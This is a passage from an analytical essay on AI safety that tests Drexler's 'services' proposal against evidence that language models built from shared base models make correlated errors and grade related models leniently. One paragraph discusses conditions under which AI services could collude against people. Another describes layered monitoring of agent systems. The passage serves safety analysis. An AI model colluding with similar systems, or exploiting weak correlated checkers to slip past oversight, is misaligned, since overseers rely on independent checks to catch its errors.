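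Studies of real multi-agent systems suggest that unclear roles and bad handoffs are common. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a study that classified failures in 1,642 run records from seven software frameworks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures in one breakdown came from faulty specifications or system design, such as ambiguous roles, and about 37% from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or missing context. The rest came from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. These figures are shares of failures, not failure rates, so they can't show whether a single agent would have been safer. But they suggest that testing each agent alone would miss many problems.

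Drexler anticipated part of this. *Reframing Superintelligence* warns that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and calls for more research on how to avoid them. He expected such problems to be easier to handle than a self-modifying agent that resists control. He may be right, but that compares services with the most dangerous alternative. A hospital might instead be choosing between ten linked services and one general model that reads the whole letter, and the general model has no handoff where the allergy could be lost.

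### Services that share a base model

Drexler's proposal relies on services that check one another, and he calls diversity among AI systems "essential to providing independent checks". If developers build most services from a few general models, much of that diversity may disappear. If a service makes an error in 1 case in 100 and an independent checker misses 1 error in 100, an error gets through once in 10,000 cases. If the checker is built from the same general model as the service and misses half the errors, one gets through every 200 cases.

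In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking wrong answers at random. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and an answer key can contain mistakes.

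The questions can't explain why some pairs of models agreed more than others. In a larger set of results from 349 models, two models with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, and two from the same company about 7 points more often. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was based on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks the two best available models may therefore get less independent checking than one who picks a less accurate but more unusual checker.

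Kim, Garg and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. The marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it approved wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from its own company. If a developer uses a related model to mark a service's tests, the marker can miss errors that the two models share.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But errors would be correlated even among forecasters with nothing in common, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an event that seemed unlikely happens. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 difficult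 science questions, and models from different companies often gave the same wrong answers with high confidence. The sample was too small to show that the models shared more mistakes than chance would produce.

Shared base models also have advantages. A developer who finds a flaw in the general model can fix it once and update every service built on it, though each service then needs retesting. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that copies of one model may also coordinate better and conflict less. The researchers take seriously the possibility that general AI will first emerge from many narrower agents working together. They propose several layers of protection, including monitoring, regulation and rules for how agents trade, but note that the layers provide robust protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

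Similarity between services may matter for deliberate deception as well as for mistakes. Drexler argues that services are unlikely to collude against people if they have different histories, knowledge and roles, and he lists similarity between services as one condition that makes collusion easier. Services fine-tuned from one general model have different roles but share most of their history.

Narrow training could help developers check a service's output, even if it doesn't make the service itself more accurate. A specialist model trained from scratch on separate data inherits no flaws from a general model, so it might catch errors that a fine-tuned checker would miss. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared only language models, so their results can't show how large this benefit would be. To show that a checker misses fewer than 10% of a service's errors, developers need to test it on about 30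 errors and find that it catches them all. If the service makes one error in 100 cases, collecting 30 errors takes about 3,000 cases.
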